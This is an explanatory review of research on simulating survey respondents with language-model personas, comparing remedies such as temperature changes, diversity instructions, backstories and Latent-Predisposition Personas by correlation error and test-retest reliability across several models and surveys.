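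Ma and Powell got a more favourable result in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, finding that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between pairs of human attitudes. Both findings can be true. For example, if every simulated correlation were twice the human value, the model would still rank the pairs correctly by how closely they are related, but it would exaggerate the strength of each relationship.

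### How random answers lower the correlation error

Bang and colleagues compute a correlation error, which measures how far the simulated correlations between all pairs of questions are from the human ones. If a simulation's correlations are too strong, making its answers more random can reduce this error, because noise weakens correlations.

In their results for Qwen on the op-ed study, noise alone could account for the whole improvement from a higher temperature. With ordinary personas, correlations between topics were 1.21 times the human level and reliability was 52 percent of the human level. (These figures, and those below unless stated otherwise, were calculated after adjusting each party's answer shares to match those of a separate human sample.) A higher temperature lowered reliability to 34 percent and the correlation error from 1.65 to 1.48. If correlations shrink in proportion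 to reliability, the ratio of 1.21 should fall to 1.21 × 34/52 = 0.79, and it actually fell to 0.86.

Drawing every answer separately can also make the correlations between answers too weak. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained models on individual survey answers and then simulated people in countries the models had not seen. The simulated people gave each answer about as often as real people did, but their answers to related questions were barely correlated. Their remedy requires training on complete questionnaires from real people, so it is not a prompting method.

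The Lithuanian survey shows the same trade-off. *Probable but Not Valid* tests 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. Drawing one answer at random from these probabilities brought the answer shares closer to the human ones than rounding the average did. But it made the pattern of correlations less similar to the human pattern in all 14 models, and cut the similarity score by more than half in seven of them. The score compares which correlations are high and which are low, ignoring their overall level, so a simulation can't improve it just by weakening correlations that are too strong.

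Bang and colleagues compare remedies at equal reliability so that noisier answers give no advantage. For each type of persona, they vary the randomness of the answers by lowering the temperature from 3 to far below 1. They then compare the types' correlation errors at the point where each type's reliability is 90 percent of the human level.

### Temperature, instructions and life stories

The table shows Qwen's results on the op-ed study, first with the settings that scored best on a combined measure of correlations and reliability, then with answers sharpened until they were about as consistent as human answers. Reliability is shown relative to the human level.

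| Persona | Correlation error | Reliability | Error after sharpening | Reliability after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six traits, higher temperature | 1.48 | 34% | 2.54 | 94% |
| Six traits and a diversity instruction | 1.52 | 44% | 2.24 | 93% |
| First-person backstory | 1.51 | 33% | 2.51 | 95% |
| Generated life story | 1.46 | 43% | 2.29 | 99% |

In the first row, sharpening replaces the higher temperature. A second sample of real people had an error of 1.10. All four fixes seem to work fairly well until the simulated people must answer consistently, which raises the error by 47 to 72 percent. With less randomness, most members of a party give the party's typical answers, and the excessive correlations return.

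The diversity instruction tells the model that real people often hold mixed views and that it should answer as an individual. Before any adjustment, it lowered the correlations between topics by at most about 15 percent and made the spread within parties even smaller. The instruction is the same for every persona, so it gives the model no information about how a particular person differs from their party.

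On Qwen, Anthology's matched backstories were the most reliable of the common remedies, at 59 percent of the human level, but their error was higher, at 1.87. Bang and colleagues' version may understate how well the method works, because the original uses a base model to write the stories, while they had only tuned models and a collection of 400 stories.

Low reliability matters most in a simulation that surveys the same people twice. In the op-ed study, real people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases. Under the common remedies, the simulated people did so in 14.9 to 18.1 percent. A researcher who used these simulated people to study how opinions change would find about twice as much change as among real people, even if nothing had happened between the two rounds.

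### Latent-Predisposition Personas

Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP) try to put stable differences where the other remedies put noise. Bang and colleagues start from the six traits and proceed as follows:

1. **Draw a level of political engagement.** A quarter of personas follow politics very closely, 35 percent follow it somewhat and 40 percent rarely do. One sentence in the prompt describes this.
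2. **Draw values.** The persona rates six values, such as tradition, security and personal success, as not very, somewhat or very important. The draws ignore party, so they can link opinions in ways that cut across it.
3. **Draw a deviation for each topic.** The prompt might state that someone's views on taxes are noticeably more conservative than those of most people who share their politics. Highly engaged personas get no deviations. Moderately engaged ones match their side on about half of topics and differ noticeably on about 5 percent. For personas who rarely follow politics, the figures are 19 and 47 percent.
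4. **Sharpen the answers.** The software reads the answer probabilities and applies a temperature of 0.15. If a persona gives four answers probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they become about 86, 13, 1 and 0 percent.
5. **Calibrate to human totals.** The software shifts the simulated answers up or down the scale until their shares match human totals, either for the whole population or for each party separately.

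The first three steps use random draws, but each persona keeps the draws it gets. A persona that is unusually liberal on taxes will therefore remain so in the next round and on every tax question.

Calibration changes the shares of the answers but keeps their order. Suppose the simulated shares of answers 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 60 and 20 percent, and the human shares are 40, 40 and 20 percent. A third of the 2s have to become 1s, so calibration moves a third of each persona's probability of answering 2 to answer 1. A persona that always answered 2 now answers 1 a third of the time.

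This explains why some of the other personas can't reach human reliability. If everyone in a party gives the same answer, calibration can produce the right shares only by adding randomness. If the personas already differ, sharpening can make some of them consistently answer 1 and others 2, so calibration has less to change.

### How much this helps

The table compares LPP's correlation errors at 90 percent of human reliability with those of the best of six other persona types. Where a type's reliability never fell that low, the table uses its least reliable setting. The last column gives the share of the gap between the best alternative and the human floor that LPP closed.

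| Model and survey | Best alternative | LPP | Human floor | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, op-ed study | 2.15 | 1.65 | 1.10 | 48% |
| Qwen, GSS | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 39% |
| Qwen, spending study | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 32% |
| Gemma, op-ed study | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 43% |
| Gemma, GSS | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Gemma, spending study | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 18% |

LPP had the lowest error in all six cases, though chance could explain the differences in the spending study. Bang and colleagues chose the settings using Qwen and half of the op-ed respondents, then changed only the topic names for the other surveys. The gains on the GSS are therefore good evidence that the method isn't fitted to one questionnaire.

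Prompt length doesn't explain the gain. When hobbies and daily routines replaced the political details, Qwen's error on the op-ed study was 2.10, compared with 1.68 for the full method at its chosen settings. The deviations contributed most, since removing them raised the error to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. Removing the values slightly raised Qwen's error and slightly lowered Gemma's, so the evidence for including them is mixed.

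On Qwen, the researchers got most of the same gain by shifting the answer probabilities in software, without mentioning deviations in the prompt. The error at 90 percent reliability was 1.74, close to LPP's 1.65. On Gemma, this hardly helped (2.46, compared with LPP's 1.70), so the model's own interpretation of the deviations evidently matters there.

Like coin flips that each respondent keeps, the deviations aren't facts about the respondents, and LPP doesn't try to predict any individual's answers. But the deviations give a persona the same leaning on related questions and are most common among people with little interest in politics, so they can reproduce some of the structure of public opinion. They have to cover every topic in the survey. When the prompts in the op-ed study stated deviations for only three of the five topics, the other two topics' correlations with the rest stayed about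 as inflated as with ordinary personas.

The method only partly corrected the simulations' exaggerated reactions to messages. In the spending study, other groups had first read a news-style text on crime, terrorism, health care or the economy. Reading about a topic moved real people's support for spending on it by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Qwen's ordinary personas moved by 0.64 and its LPP personas by 0.39, before any sharpening or calibration. On Gemma, LPP personas reduced the shift from 0.45 to 0.31. The simulated effect was still at least three times the real one, so a company or campaign that tested a message this way would greatly overestimate its effect.

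Results on GPT-6.1 Sol were also mixed. When calibration used totals for the whole population, LPP's correlation error was 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the next best method. When it used totals for each party, LPP's error was 2.22, higher than the best alternative's 1.91. The model applied each deviation to every question on the topic, which made answers within a topic about twice as correlated as real people's answers.

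### Which steps need more than a prompt

| Step | What the researcher changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, values and deviations | The persona prompt | A short name for each survey topic |
| Sharpening | The answer probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Calibration for the whole population | The simulated answers | Human answer shares for the same questions |
| Calibration by party | The simulated answers | The same shares for each party |

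A researcher without token probabilities can get the same effect as sharpening by setting the temperature to 0.15, if the interface allows it and the answer is a single digit. Bang and colleagues couldn't sharpen GPT-6.1 Sol's answers because the interface they used returned no probabilities.

Calibration is a bigger obstacle, because someone with a new question has no human totals for it. Without calibration, LPP's error on the op-ed study at 90 percent reliability was 1.87 on Qwen, compared with 2.32 for the next best method, Anthology. On Gemma the two were nearly equal (2.13 and 2.12). Older totals worked well on the GSS. With shares from the 2022 survey, LPP still had a clearly lower error at equal reliability than the alternatives in the 2024 simulation.

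### Models that repeat themselves and models that waver

These results seem to conflict with those of Jang and colleagues, who found that 57 percent of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls, and 80 percent produced one answer in more than 90 percent of calls. Bang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen's answers vary too much from one draw to the next.

The main reason is that the studies tested different models. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this test. In the op-ed study, GPT-6.1 Sol was also very consistent, at 1.38 times human reliability before calibration, and Gemma was at about the human level. Only Qwen3.8-27B was far below it. Model family doesn't reliably predict consistency, because the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B concentrated heavily on single answers when asked to follow a stated distribution.

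A model's answers can also have nearly the right total spread when its simulated people differ too little from each other and each answers too inconsistently. Qwen's answers within each party had 91 percent of the human standard deviation, but they were only about half as reliable as those of real people, whose retest correlations in the op-ed study ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, depending on how partisan they were. Roughly two thirds of the variance in Qwen's answers is therefore noise, and part of the remaining third is the exaggerated difference between parties.

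The right remedy depends on which fault is larger. The table compares correlation error and reliability on the op-ed study.

| Remedy | Qwen: error, reliability | Gemma: error, reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personas | 1.65, 52% | 2.64, 98% |
| Higher temperature | 1.48, 34% | 2.51, 90% |
| Sharpening only | 2.46, 86% | 2.71, 106% |
| LPP without sharpening | 1.50, 54% | 1.83, 118% |
| Full LPP | 1.68, 95% | 1.84, 124% |

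Gemma's simulated people differed too little from one another, and sharpening did not help. Qwen required both LPP and sharpening, because sharpening alone made its simulated people consistent but too alike, while LPP without sharpening left their answers unreliable. Raising the temperature made Qwen's main problem worse and barely improved Gemma's results.

A researcher should run each persona several times to see how consistent its answers are before choosing a remedy. The personas need stable differences between them in either case. A lower temperature is the better choice if their answers are less consistent than people's, while a little added noise may be realistic if they are more consistent. On Gemma, letting the LPP personas answer more randomly lowered their correlation error from 1.84 to 1.70.

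### Testing prompt perturbation for reliability

Prompt perturbation redraws the wording and option order for every call, so it adds variation within each simulated person's answers. Jang and colleagues link its benefit to this variation. Across 20 questions, total variation distance (TV) fell by about 0.27 for each additional nat of entropy in a persona's repeated answers. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave a fairly similar improvement, reducing TV by 0.21 per nat.

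For a model like GPT-4o, which often repeats one answer, some of this variation may bring the simulated people closer to real ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, it would probably reduce a reliability that is already too low. The tests that Jang and colleagues ran on party differences looked at one question at a time, so they don't show whether a person's answers go together properly. A reliability test would add the following steps:

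1. Ask every persona each question twice, drawing a new wording and option order each time.
2. Compute the reliability within each party and compare it with a human retest.
3. Take the unperturbed answers and add plain random noise until their reliability is the same.
4. Compare the two simulations' correlation errors and party differences.

Even if the perturbed answers do better in the last step, the simulated people may still answer too inconsistently for a study that follows them over time.

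In a related test, Bang and colleagues reworded the questions for a second round but kept each persona the same. All types of persona became less reliable. On Qwen, the common remedies fell to between 32 and 44 percent of the human level, while LPP fell from 95 to 83 percent. On Gemma, LPP still matched the human level, while the common remedies ranged from 37 to 89 percent.
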